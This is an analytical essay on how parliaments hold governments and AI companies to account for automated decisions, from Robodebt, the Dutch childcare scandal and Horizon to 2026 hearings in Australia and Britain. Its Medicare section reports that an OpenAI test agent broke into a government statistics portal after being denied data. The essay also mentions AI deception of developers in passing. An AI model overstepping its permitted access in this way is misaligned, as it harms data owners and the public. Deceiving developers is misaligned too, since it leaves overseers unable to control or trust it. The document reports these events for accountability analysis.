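A committee of the Senate, Australia's upper house, criticised the scheme in 2017, more than two years before it ended. But officials had deceived the Ombudsman, and the resulting report gave their minister, Tudge, a defence against that criticism in Parliament.

A second Senate inquiry began in 2019. That November, the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone, after the Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process broke the law. The Federal Court ruled against a debt based on averaging the same month. The Australian Senate records that the committee held ten public hearings and asked repeatedly about the legal advice. The minister claimed public interest immunity, which allows a government to withhold information when disclosure would harm the public. The committee rejected the claim in February 2020 and recommended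 that the Senate order answers to all outstanding questions, and the Senate did so.

That vote was possible because Australian governments often lack a majority in the Senate. But the committee still had to reject further immunity claims in later interim reports. It published five interim reports before its final one, *Accountability and justice*, whose subtitle called for a royal commission and from which government senators dissented.

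The fuller account came only after voters changed the government in May 2022. The new government set up the Royal Commission in August, and the commission reported the following July. Unlike the Senate committee, the commission worked under a government that had no interest in protecting the ministers concerned.

### Who bore the consequences of Robodebt

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, eleven years after the cabinet committee approved the scheme, that body found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

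The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corruption. The Royal Commission had been harsher about Campbell, concluding that she knew the proposal would mislead cabinet and chose to stay silent. The two bodies were answering different questions, since conduct can be a serious failure of duty without meeting the statutory definition of corruption. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the anti-corruption commission blamed the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

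Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted. Prosecutors could not use key admissions from the investigation, and the commission thought the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators with strong powers to compel people to talk may therefore get a better account of what happened but a weaker criminal case. Parliaments face a similar choice when they compel testimony from someone they would also like to see punished.

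The political consequences are harder to measure. The government lost the election, but voters had many other reasons to reject it. Payne and Porter had left the Human Services and Social Services portfolios long before the facts came out.

### The Dutch benefits office and its risk model

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare allowance to parents in advance and can demand it back later. Until 2011 its computer systems were inadequate and it could check claims only after payment, sometimes five years later. In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to obtain other Dutch benefits, and ministers promised to check more claims before paying them.

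The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes a risk model that chose which claims to check. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

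A high score did not cancel anyone's allowance. It sent the claim to an official, who could ask for more documents. What ruined families was how the authority treated the errors it found, under rules that people had made and mostly applied by hand:

- **All or nothing.** A parent who had received €10,000 for a year's childcare and had left out a signature could have to repay the whole €10,000, although the money had gone to the childcare provider.
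- **Group treatment.** An anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies, and the authority stopped the allowances of whole groups of their clients. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, in which 80 per cent of the parents were assumed to be in the wrong. They had no figures to support this.
- **Malice or gross negligence.** Parents with this label could not get a repayment plan that matched their income. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority applied it to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later sample suggested that it was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases by the standards of 2020.

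The all-or-nothing rule did not come from the statute. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that the authority could reclaim a smaller, proportionate sum, but also called the stricter reading "arguable". The authority chose the stricter reading, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Parliament was also partly responsible, because it passed the benefits law in 2005 without a hardship clause. The cabinet had in effect argued that the benefits office should run like a machine and that exceptions would interfere with this.

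### How information failed to reach the Dutch parliament

Parents wrote to the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, in 2013 and 2014 about the large sums they had to repay. Ministers treated such letters as isolated cases. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on one group of families, known as CAF 11 after the number of the investigation into their childcare agency. The investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the authority had still stopped the parents' allowances.

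Less than a month later, a member of the House asked in writing whether parents had suffered unnecessarily. Eric Wiebes, the responsible state secretary (a junior minister), replied that there was no evidence of this. In 2020 he told the parliamentary inquiry that his answer had been wrong and "idiotic".

The tax authority had better information than Wiebes did. In March 2017 a technical coordinator at the benefits office wrote a memo that listed the authority's errors and recommended compensation. Her managers rejected the advice, and nobody told Wiebes. The House did not see the most important parts of the memo until late 2020. NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) reports that after a meeting in 2019, officials suggested not filing the memo so that it would not turn up in answers to parliamentary questions or freedom of information requests.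 Their superiors did not object. The memo came out after questions from Pieter Omtzigt, a member of a governing party, although majority members usually protect ministers.

Ministers also refused some requests under what became known as the Rutte doctrine, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The doctrine protected officials' personal policy views from disclosure. The inquiry committee accepted that such protection can be legitimate but found that the government regularly applied it too broadly.

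Disorder caused some of the failure. The committee found poor records in every ministry it examined, and ministers complained that information did not get through a "layer of loam". But the committee also found that officials had supplied or withheld information to achieve a particular legal or political result. A member who receives an incomplete answer usually can't tell whether the omission was deliberate or the result of disorder.

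### A short inquiry and a cabinet's resignation

The House set up its interrogation committee in July 2020. Its eight members demanded documents, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath for two weeks in November, and reported on 17 December. They concluded that the tax authority had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and they also blamed legislators and judges.

The committee's remit excluded the use of blacklists and of risk profiles that included nationality. The best-known parliamentary report on the scandal hardly examined the algorithm, which matters to anyone who cites the scandal as evidence about algorithms. Most of what is known about the model's discrimination comes from the data protection authority.

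Rutte at first refused to step down, as NL Times' *Rutte rejects call to step down due to childcare subsidy scandal* reported the day after publication. His whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. One minister had already left over the affair in 2019, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Dutch committee issues scathing report into benefit system* (2020).

A cabinet's resignation is the heaviest sanction in a parliamentary system, but this one had milder consequences for its members than it might seem. An election was due in March anyway, Rutte's party won it, and he became prime minister again. The House had acted much faster in 2014, when it forced out an earlier state secretary, Frans Weekers, because a change in the rules on bank accounts had delayed many people's benefits. The late payments affected many voters at once, while the unjust repayment demands affected fewer people, whom officials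 had described as fraudsters.

In February 2024 many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). By then another parliamentary inquiry had taken up the House's own role, which the 2020 committee had to leave aside. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service* describes the inquiry's origins.

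### The Post Office and its software supplier

In Britain, Parliament depended on the state-owned Post Office and its supplier, the Japanese company Fujitsu, for information about Horizon, the accounting system that Post Office branches used from 1999. Faults in the software could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office held the people who ran the branches liable and prosecuted many of them itself. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

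The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the first detailed account of problems with the Post Office's Horizon software in 2009. In 2010 the minister for postal affairs, Ed Davey, at first declined to meet the campaigner Alan Bates because the government kept an "arm's length relationship" with the company. A Commons committee questioned the Post Office's chief executive in 2015, and the company continued to defend Horizon. In December 2019 the High Court found that the software's faults could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

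Under the arm's-length arrangement, ministers remained formally responsible for the Post Office, since the state owned the company and a minister still answered questions about it. But the minister repeated what the Post Office told the department, and the Post Office depended on Fujitsu for much of what it knew about Horizon. A member who asked the minister a question in 2012 was therefore at least two organisations away from anyone who could inspect the code. Fujitsu answered to the Post Office under a contract and had no regular duty to explain itself to Parliament.

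In 2024, about 25 years after Horizon was introduced, Parliament passed an Act that overturned convictions in bulk, which no court has the power to do. A television drama had by then made the affair a national issue. The same year, Fujitsu's European head told a Commons committee that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation.

### Invented references in South Africa

A newer failure came to light much faster. In 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy because it cited works that did not exist. Language models sometimes invent references that look real, a fault known as hallucination. ITWeb reports that the parliamentary committee for his department questioned him a month after the withdrawal.

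Members found the department's presentation too short and too focused on remedies, when they wanted to know what had happened. The department's most senior official told them that staff had used ChatGPT to edit the document. She added that the department had traced the source of the false references but would give details only after an internal investigation. Malatsi admitted that nobody had checked each reference, and said that the ministry had seen no sign of undeclared AI use at any stage.

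The department had suspended two officials, and some members feared that these officials would become scapegoats for its lack of oversight. Green's work on human oversight partly supports that fear. Malatsi accepted that the department had no system for detecting undeclared AI text, which is more a failure of management than of the two officials. An unpaid panel of six experts is now helping to correct the policy, and the department aims to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027.

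The case was easy to detect because the department had published the draft for comment, so any reader could look up a reference and find nothing. The policy had also not yet affected anyone's rights or income. These conditions will not always apply. If an official had used the same program to summarise a benefit claimant's medical file, the invented passage would have been in a confidential record, and only the claimant would have had much reason to look for it.

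### Diella, the minister who is not a minister

In September 2025 Albanian prime minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to the Tirana Times (2025).

Diella is not legally a minister. DW reports that the president approved a cabinet of 16 members that does not include Diella, and that the system has no legal existence. The decree makes Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The Tirana Times places this clause in a different decree, the one that made Rama prime minister, but both outlets agree that he is responsible for Diella.

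Rama therefore answers for the system in parliament, so Albania formally has no responsibility gap. However, members who are unhappy with procurement can't demand a minister's dismissal and leave the government in office, as they could with an ordinary minister. They have to challenge the prime minister, whose majority has good reason to defend him. The title could also mislead the public about who made a decision if the government attributed an unpopular contract to Diella's impartial judgement.

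The opposition objected to the decree as soon as the president signed it, according to the Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. Opposition leader Sali Berisha called Diella unconstitutional and said his party would go to the Constitutional Court, Channels Television reported. No ruling appears to have followed so far, and the arrangement remains in force. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock* describes lawsuits over the system and corruption investigations involving its creators.

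If those investigations lead to convictions, they would confirm that somebody has to choose, build and configure a procurement system, and that a person who wants to rig tenders can start at that stage. They would show little about whether software can take bribes. Parliament would learn more by asking about the people who do this work and their contracts than by debating Diella's title.

### How long the facts took to emerge

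The three older cases have long enough histories to compare.

| Case | Practice began | Early warning | Authoritative account | Years from start to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Legal advice within government, 2014 | Royal Commission, 2023 | 8 |
| Dutch childcare allowance | 2009 | Legal advice that milder treatment was possible, 2009 | Parliamentary committee, 2020 | 11 |
| Horizon | 1999 | Press report, 2009 | High Court, 2019 | 20 |

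The length of each delay depends partly on the dates chosen. The Dutch delay is only seven years if counted from the creation of the anti-fraud team in 2013, and the Australian Senate already knew much about Robodebt by 2017. On any reasonable count, though, the delay lasted longer than a parliamentary term, so some of the ministers who had approved the practice had left their posts before parliament understood it.

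In Australia and the Netherlands, most of the delay came before anyone with the power to compel evidence began to investigate. The Dutch committee then needed less than six months to reconstruct the system, and Australia's Royal Commission needed less than a year. In the Horizon case, by contrast, claimants needed technical experts and years of litigation to show what the software could do, and the public inquiry published the first volume of its findings only in 2025.

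Journalists, victims and their lawyers did most of the early work of exposing the problems in all three cases, and individual members of parliament then kept asking about them. McCubbins and Schwartz use the term "fire alarms" for this kind of oversight, in which outsiders alert legislators to problems. In these cases the warnings had little effect for years. Legislators heard the complaints but could not overcome the official reply that the system was lawful or the case exceptional.

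### Automation or ordinary concealment

Robodebt best fits the explanation of concealment, because a government lawyer had seen the flaw before the launch. A law allowing computers to make decisions would not have helped, because the calculation was unlawful whether a person or a computer performed it. Large-scale averaging began with a manual programme in July 2015, a year before the online system. In 2017 Tudge added a manual step before the software could apply an average, but the unlawful debts continued.

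Automation made the harm much larger. Under the earlier practice, officials usually had some other evidence before they relied on an average. The scheme required claimants to find that evidence themselves, so the department could accuse hundreds of thousands of people with little effort. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of the people the department tried to contact did not respond, and under the scheme's rules it could raise debts against such people.

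Only two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations come under the heading of automated decision-making. They call for a consistent legal framework, with algorithms open to independent experts, and for a body to audit such systems. Many more concern government lawyers, honest cabinet papers and the duty to help the Ombudsman.

One element of the Dutch case does fit the argument about opacity. Parents could not know that citizenship had raised their score, and since each saw only her own file, none could have shown the pattern. Only a regulator with access to the model could establish it. The rest of the scandal could have happened with paper files. Officials applied a harsh rule in bulk, courts approved it, and the people at the top did not ask how many families it affected.

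Software is most plausibly the original cause in the Horizon affair, because the accounts were wrong and most branch managers could not prove it. Even there, the Post Office kept prosecuting after people had told it about faults. In South Africa the software probably produced the false references, but someone also failed to disclose or check its work. The internal investigation had not finished when Malatsi appeared before the committee, so it is too early to say whether anyone hid anything.

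These findings also bear on the argument that democracy needs officials who can refuse. Australian and Dutch officials objected in writing, but their objections stopped nothing at the time. The objections were more valuable later as evidence, because inquiries could find the lawyer's advice, Taylor's email and the coordinator's memo and ask superiors what they had done about them.

### Cases that nobody noticed

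Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often automated decisions escape parliamentary scrutiny, because they are famous for having gone badly wrong and been found out. All three of the older systems were used to demand money from people, and a person who gets a false bill for thousands of euros has a strong reason to complain. Less visible harms, such as a lower place on a waiting list, may never be noticed. Most countries do not have a complete public list of the systems their departments use.

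The sample also leaves out successes. If a department corrects a faulty program after one question from a member, no royal commission will write about it. Countries with weak courts, a timid press or no independent ombudsman are missing too, and their failures may have been worse.

The age of these systems limits the comparison with advanced AI. Robodebt was arithmetic, Horizon was conventional accounting software, and the Dutch model only ranked claims for checking. An inquiry could recalculate a Robodebt payment years later and get the same answer. This may not be possible with generative AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* reports that the computer scientist Jie Lu told a Senate inquiry that such a system can produce different content from the same input.

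Inquiries into newer systems will therefore depend more on what departments stored at the time. The Royal Commission could trace the removal of "averaging" because officials had emailed drafts to one another and argued over the wording. If one official had asked a language model to make the proposal more acceptable to cabinet, the only records might have been a single prompt and the final text. Departments could keep the prompts and drafts, but the Dutch memo shows how easily officials can decide that a document should not be filed.

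## Parliamentary hearings with AI companies

Fujitsu had no regular duty to explain itself to Parliament about Horizon, and companies that develop advanced AI are in much the same position. Their executives answer to owners, customers, courts and any regulator with power over them. Parliaments can still question them, as committees in Australia and Britain did in October 2026 after AI agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computers.

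A parliament can pass a law that binds an AI company, press the government to stop buying from it, or embarrass it in public, but it can't dismiss the company's executives as it can remove a minister. These possible consequences are enough to make a hearing a form of accountability under Bovens's definition. In most parliamentary systems, however, passing a law or ending government purchases needs the government's cooperation.

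### An agent in the Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent by having it research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute, failed, and then broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructs what followed from government emails and text messages:

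- **19 June.** The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal.
- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after searching through old test and training runs.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September.** Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
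- **15 September.** The agency confirms the weakness, informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security and intelligence, and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September.** The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach.

OpenAI wrote in the email that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and had created a small test file there. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident in late September.

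### What OpenAI conceded

Parliament already had a committee that could take up the matter, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which both Houses had created on 20 August (*From patchwork to playbook*, by the lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that the committee wanted to hear from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who appeared in Sydney on 6 October.

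Kwon began with an apology. According to Information Age, he told the committee that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He added that the company had learned to give notice even when its information was incomplete. Wanting more facts explains a short delay better than a long one, and OpenAI had recorded the incident at least four weeks before it wrote to anyone in Australia. In that email, it already offered to supply evidence and brief the agency's staff.

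His most important concession was that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. The committee could therefore question him only because his company had chosen to report itself. By then, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using some 7,000 specialised processors to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. No parliamentary committee could repeat that search, even if OpenAI handed over the records.

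Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, gave evidence by video link. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told members that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. This is reassuring if the search was thorough, but the members had no way to check. By its own account, OpenAI could also have truthfully told them in July that it knew of no such breach.

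At the hearing, OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and monitor the training of new models more closely, according to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The committee can refer back to Kwon's words if the company is late again. Both companies also told members that they would welcome compulsory incident reporting but acknowledged that disclosure was currently at their own discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

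### What the government's own papers added

The hearing concentrated on OpenAI's delay, but the government had been slow too. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of correspondence to Parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. According to Information Age, the correspondence showed that the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute had learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A staffer in Gallagher's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute, and the agency's security chief said it had not. The staffer suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

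The security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would disclose anything about the breach without the other's consent. Secrecy can be sensible while a weakness is being repaired, and engineers were still checking the agency's systems at the time. But the plan also shows that officials may want to control when the public learns of an incident. If a law required companies to report only to the government, parliament would depend on ministers to pass the information on.

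These papers gave Parliament a better account of the government's conduct than the hearing did, and in much less time than the Dutch or Robodebt inquiries took. Ministers owe Parliament an explanation, so a senator could ask Gallagher for her department's emails. Nobody has obtained the equivalent emails from OpenAI, which would show who knew about the breach in August and why the company waited.

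Because of that gap, Altman's absence matters beyond publicity. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story compiled partly by AI, reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman about a week before OpenAI notified the government. If that is right, the committee had good reason to ask Altman himself whether he already knew when they met, since Kwon could at best have repeated what Altman had told him.

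### New duties that do not yet bind anyone

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models.

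The recommendations themselves are more cautious. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them, including one that the government should "consider" compulsory reporting, within a time limit, of both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that a system's developers or users did not intend. Another is to explore legal protection for those who report incidents and near misses. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the document creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, so reporting remained voluntary at the end of 2026.

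The effect of such a duty would depend on its wording. If a law had required companies to report incidents within 72 hours of detecting them, OpenAI would have had to report this one by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But the agent had entered the portal almost eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the incident. A deadline that runs from detection would not have shortened that delay, and could even discourage companies from looking for incidents. The government is also considering duties to maintain security controls and manage serious risks, which would have to include monitoring for the reporting rule to work.

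Legal protection involves a similar trade-off. Companies will probably report more near misses if their reports cannot lead to fines, but too much protection would let a careless company escape punishment by confessing promptly.

The review also suggested a criminal offence that would apply to a company if a model it developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the harm, so the offence could cover what philosophers call responsibility gaps. The proposal is still only an option for officials to examine.

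OpenAI appears unlikely to face any penalty. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry in writing that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That answer does not settle whether the breach was legal. Albanese did not respond directly when asked about this at his press conference, and the government has kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons.

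### Four companies before a British committee

In July 2026 Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, welcomed three ministers to what he called the "final panel" of its AI inquiry (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The events of the summer changed that plan. On 22 September the committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sent ten questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and asked them to attend on 13 October.

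LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* and the Argentine news site Infobae describe the subjects of the letter. The committee asked about:

- independent safety tests before a company releases a model;
- compulsory reports of serious incidents, including deception by AI systems and signs that people had lost control of them;
- the AI Security Institute's access to models and training data;
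- the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release;
- international rules to prevent a "race to the bottom".

Written questions are useful because a company has to commit to answers before the hearing, and members can then ask about whatever it left out. British committees have used them with AI companies before. For example, the Treasury Committee (2025) published written responses from AI providers in October 2025.

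All four companies sent representatives, and the committee also heard from four former employees turned whistleblowers. Infobae reports that the companies disagreed about binding rules. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic wanted them and called voluntary commitments insufficient. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI was more guarded, supporting an international convention and a legal framework with some compulsory elements, beginning with incident reports. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, asked directly whether he supported a binding framework, replied that his company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing regulators for particular sectors.

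This was new and useful to legislators. OpenAI will find it harder to oppose a British reporting law now that its vice-president has asked for one, and ministers can't claim that the whole industry rejects regulation. The request is weaker evidence of motives, since a company may support binding rules because it thinks them necessary or because it expects to meet them more easily than its competitors.

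Byrne told Wired that he wanted the session to expose these differences and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A committee may have a view before it takes evidence, but a chair who announces what a hearing is meant to prove gives companies an easy reason to dismiss the committee's conclusions. The committee had reached no collective judgement by the end of the hearing. It plans to publish a report with recommendations once it has analysed the evidence.

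### An institute that cannot stop a release

The officials who appeared last may have told the committee more than the companies did. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before their release, but only when companies choose to provide them. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it could not stop a company from releasing a model the institute considered dangerous. He explained that it does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the institute, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

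Voluntary access has some advantages. In February the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the institute's "unparalleled pre-deployment access" to models, which it obtained without any legal power. Companies might share less with a body that could block their products. And if a certified model later caused harm, the company's executives could defend themselves by pointing out that the government had approved it.

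But this arrangement leaves a gap in accountability. A minister answers to Parliament for the institute's work, and Parliament can ask whether its tests were good enough. The company decides whether to release a model, so the minister can truthfully reply that the government had no power over that decision. If the institute found a serious danger and the company went ahead, Parliament could question everyone involved, but none of them would have to accept Parliament's judgement. If the minister had the power to delay a release, Parliament could hold the minister to account for how they used it.

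LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes Duff Gordon telling MPs that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough". He presented this as evidence that the company took safety seriously. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product, but also that it had built a model it considered unfit for release and that the decision to stop was entirely its own.

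### The human rights committee's longer inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of the UK Parliament, had begun an earlier inquiry into AI in July 2025 to find out what regulation might be needed to protect human rights. One witness complained that the government had delayed its promised AI bill and would probably make it too narrow to cover existing systems such as ChatGPT, according to a transcript published by Parliament.

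On 25 February 2026 the committee questioned Sherman of Meta and Ginny Badanes of Microsoft. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that members asked who should be responsible if someone came to harm after following a chatbot's bad advice. Badanes thought accountability should lie "where there's meaningful control", which could mean the developer, the business that deployed the model or a malicious user. Sherman expected courts would have to look at several parties, and neither witness proposed a legal rule.

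The answers are defensible, since responsibility varies from case to case, but they committed the companies to nothing. The members had asked about a hypothetical injury, so the witnesses could reply in general terms. Kwon could do this less easily in Sydney because his questioners had a date, a website and an email. Committees that want more than principles from a company should probably start with a particular incident.

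On 14 September 2026 the human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government can reply to the proposal without adopting it, and some of the evidence suggests that a new law would not be enough. Several existing regulators had told the committee that they lacked resources more than legal powers, whereas the AI Security Institute mainly lacks powers, at least over releases. A bill that created a regulator without funding its staff would therefore solve only part of the problem.

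### Executives who stay abroad

The committees in Sydney and London had to take whichever witnesses the companies sent. Parliaments can order people to attend, but in practice they can enforce the order only within their own country. A House of the Australian Parliament can imprison someone for contempt for up to six months or fine a company up to A$25,000, a small fraction of what OpenAI was spending each day on its search. Neither penalty would have much effect on an executive in San Francisco with no plans to visit Australia.

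Britain's sanctions are weaker still. The House of Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, ignored a committee's order to attend in 2018. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and that July he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser. A Commons committee could not have compelled Anthropic's witness in October, Booth-Smith, to attend, because he sits in the House of Lords.

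Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, showed these limits in 2018 when he declined repeated invitations to appear before a Commons committee. The committee was investigating disinformation and the misuse of Facebook users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Zuckerberg sent his chief technology officer, who did not satisfactorily answer about 40 questions. The committee then threatened to summon Zuckerberg formally the next time he entered the country. That November, members of nine parliaments met in London to question him together, but another Facebook executive attended and sat beside an empty chair. The committee later accused Zuckerberg of contempt for Parliament, but this had no further effect.

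The same committee had more success with documents. It learned that the founder of an American software company in a lawsuit with Facebook was visiting London with internal Facebook emails. Because he was in London, the committee could enforce a demand for them. It sent an officer of the House to his hotel and threatened the founder with a fine or imprisonment until he handed them over. The committee then published about 250 pages of the papers, which a California court had sealed.

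The US Congress is much better placed, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the United States. It can subpoena a company's executives or records, and refusal can lead to prosecution. Two former advisers to Donald Trump, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying subpoenas. A company would have weaker grounds than a president for resisting a subpoena, because the stricter test that the Supreme Court set in *Mazars* concerns presidents. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so Congress depends on an administration that may want to protect the witness.

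Congress can subpoena witnesses, which makes its invitations harder to refuse, so it seldom needs to use that power. Mark Zuckerberg testified for two days in April 2018 without a subpoena. In 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the heads of the social media companies Discord, Snap and X after they had declined to appear, and all three came to a hearing in January 2024.

Other parliaments could gain some of this leverage by setting conditions on access to their markets. A law could require any company that sells advanced AI in the country to name a senior local representative who has access to incident records and must answer the legislature's questions, though it would not make the chief executive appear. This would suit large markets better than small ones, which a company might leave.

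### Whether the hearings are theatre

Critics of such hearings think they let politicians look tough and companies look sorry while changing very little. The Australian hearing gives some support to this view. Near the end, an opposition member, Andrew Hastie, invited Kwon to give a 60-second "elevator pitch" for AI. This was an odd use of time, since Kwon had flown across the Pacific to explain a security breach. The public also had only 16 working days to comment on 14 terms of reference, and a petition on the campaign site GetUp had already objected to the short deadline. The petition also raised the suspicion, without offering evidence, that the two main parties had settled the committee's findings in advance.

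The order of events is the critics' stronger evidence. The Australian government ordered its review in September and was already considering compulsory reporting when Kwon testified, so the November announcement came after the hearing but was not necessarily a result of it. The breach and the press coverage of it would probably have led to a similar announcement.

An earlier inquiry suggests that a committee achieves less without a scandal behind it. The Australian Senate's committee on adopting AI published its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply some 16 months later, on 1 April 2026. After the Medicare breach, by contrast, ministers accepted 18 recommendations from their own officials in about two months.

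American experience is also a reason for patience. Altman, a witness at the hearing covered in The National's *US Senate holds hearing on regulating AI* (2023), proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Congress did not create one, and two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for the United States.

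Hearings have some effect, even if they are also theatre. In October 2026 they gave the public its first statement from OpenAI that Australia might never have discovered the breach, and its first from a senior British official that her country's safety regime for advanced AI was voluntary. Opponents of compulsory rules now have to argue against those statements. The prospect of a hearing may also deter companies from delaying, since executives know they might have to explain a delay on camera, but nobody has measured this effect for AI companies.

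### Why testimony is weak evidence about conduct

A hearing is good evidence of what a company is willing to say in public, but much poorer evidence of what it did. The company chooses the witness, and the British committee heard mainly from policy and government relations staff, who can describe their employer's position accurately without knowing what happened during a training run. Members have a few minutes each, so a witness can often avoid an awkward question by talking until the time runs out.

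The penalties for a misleading answer also vary. Lying to Congress is a crime, whereas British committees rarely put witnesses under oath and the Commons is reluctant to punish contempt. Most misleading testimony is not false, however. For example, a witness can truthfully report that the company found no further incidents without mentioning how few records it searched.

Former employees can correct some of this, because they have seen the company from inside and have less reason to protect it. The four whistleblowers gave the British committee a source that the companies had not selected. But former employees' knowledge dates from before they left, and they may have strong opinions about the company's direction. Their evidence is most valuable when it helps a committee identify which document to ask for.

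In the Medicare case, the best check on OpenAI's account was the government's own server logs. Security staff at Services Australia searched them for anything the agent had done that the company's email left out. They could do this because the agent had entered a government computer. When an event takes place entirely on a company's machines, such as a test in which a model deceives its developers, the only logs belong to the company.

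## Audits, registers and written questions

The logs of a system run inside a government department belong to the state, so a parliament has a stronger claim to see them than to see a company's test records. But members have to know that a system exists before they can ask about it. They can find out from a register published by the government, from an audit, or from a minister's answer to a written question, and Britain has tried all three.

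### What a register entry contains

An algorithm register is a published list of the automated systems that public bodies use, with each system's purpose, owner and supplier. British public bodies write the entries themselves, following a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use it.

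Each entry has a plain summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The government minister Jones (2025) wrote in a letter after a House of Lords debate, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, that an entry includes how and why the body uses the tool, the risks it has identified, what it has done about them, and how to contact the team responsible. The template also has fields for the supplier, the part staff play in the decision and the model's measured performance.

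The official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* covers tools that strongly influence decisions that directly or indirectly affect the public, and tools that the public uses directly, such as chatbots. It would not cover a program that books meeting rooms.

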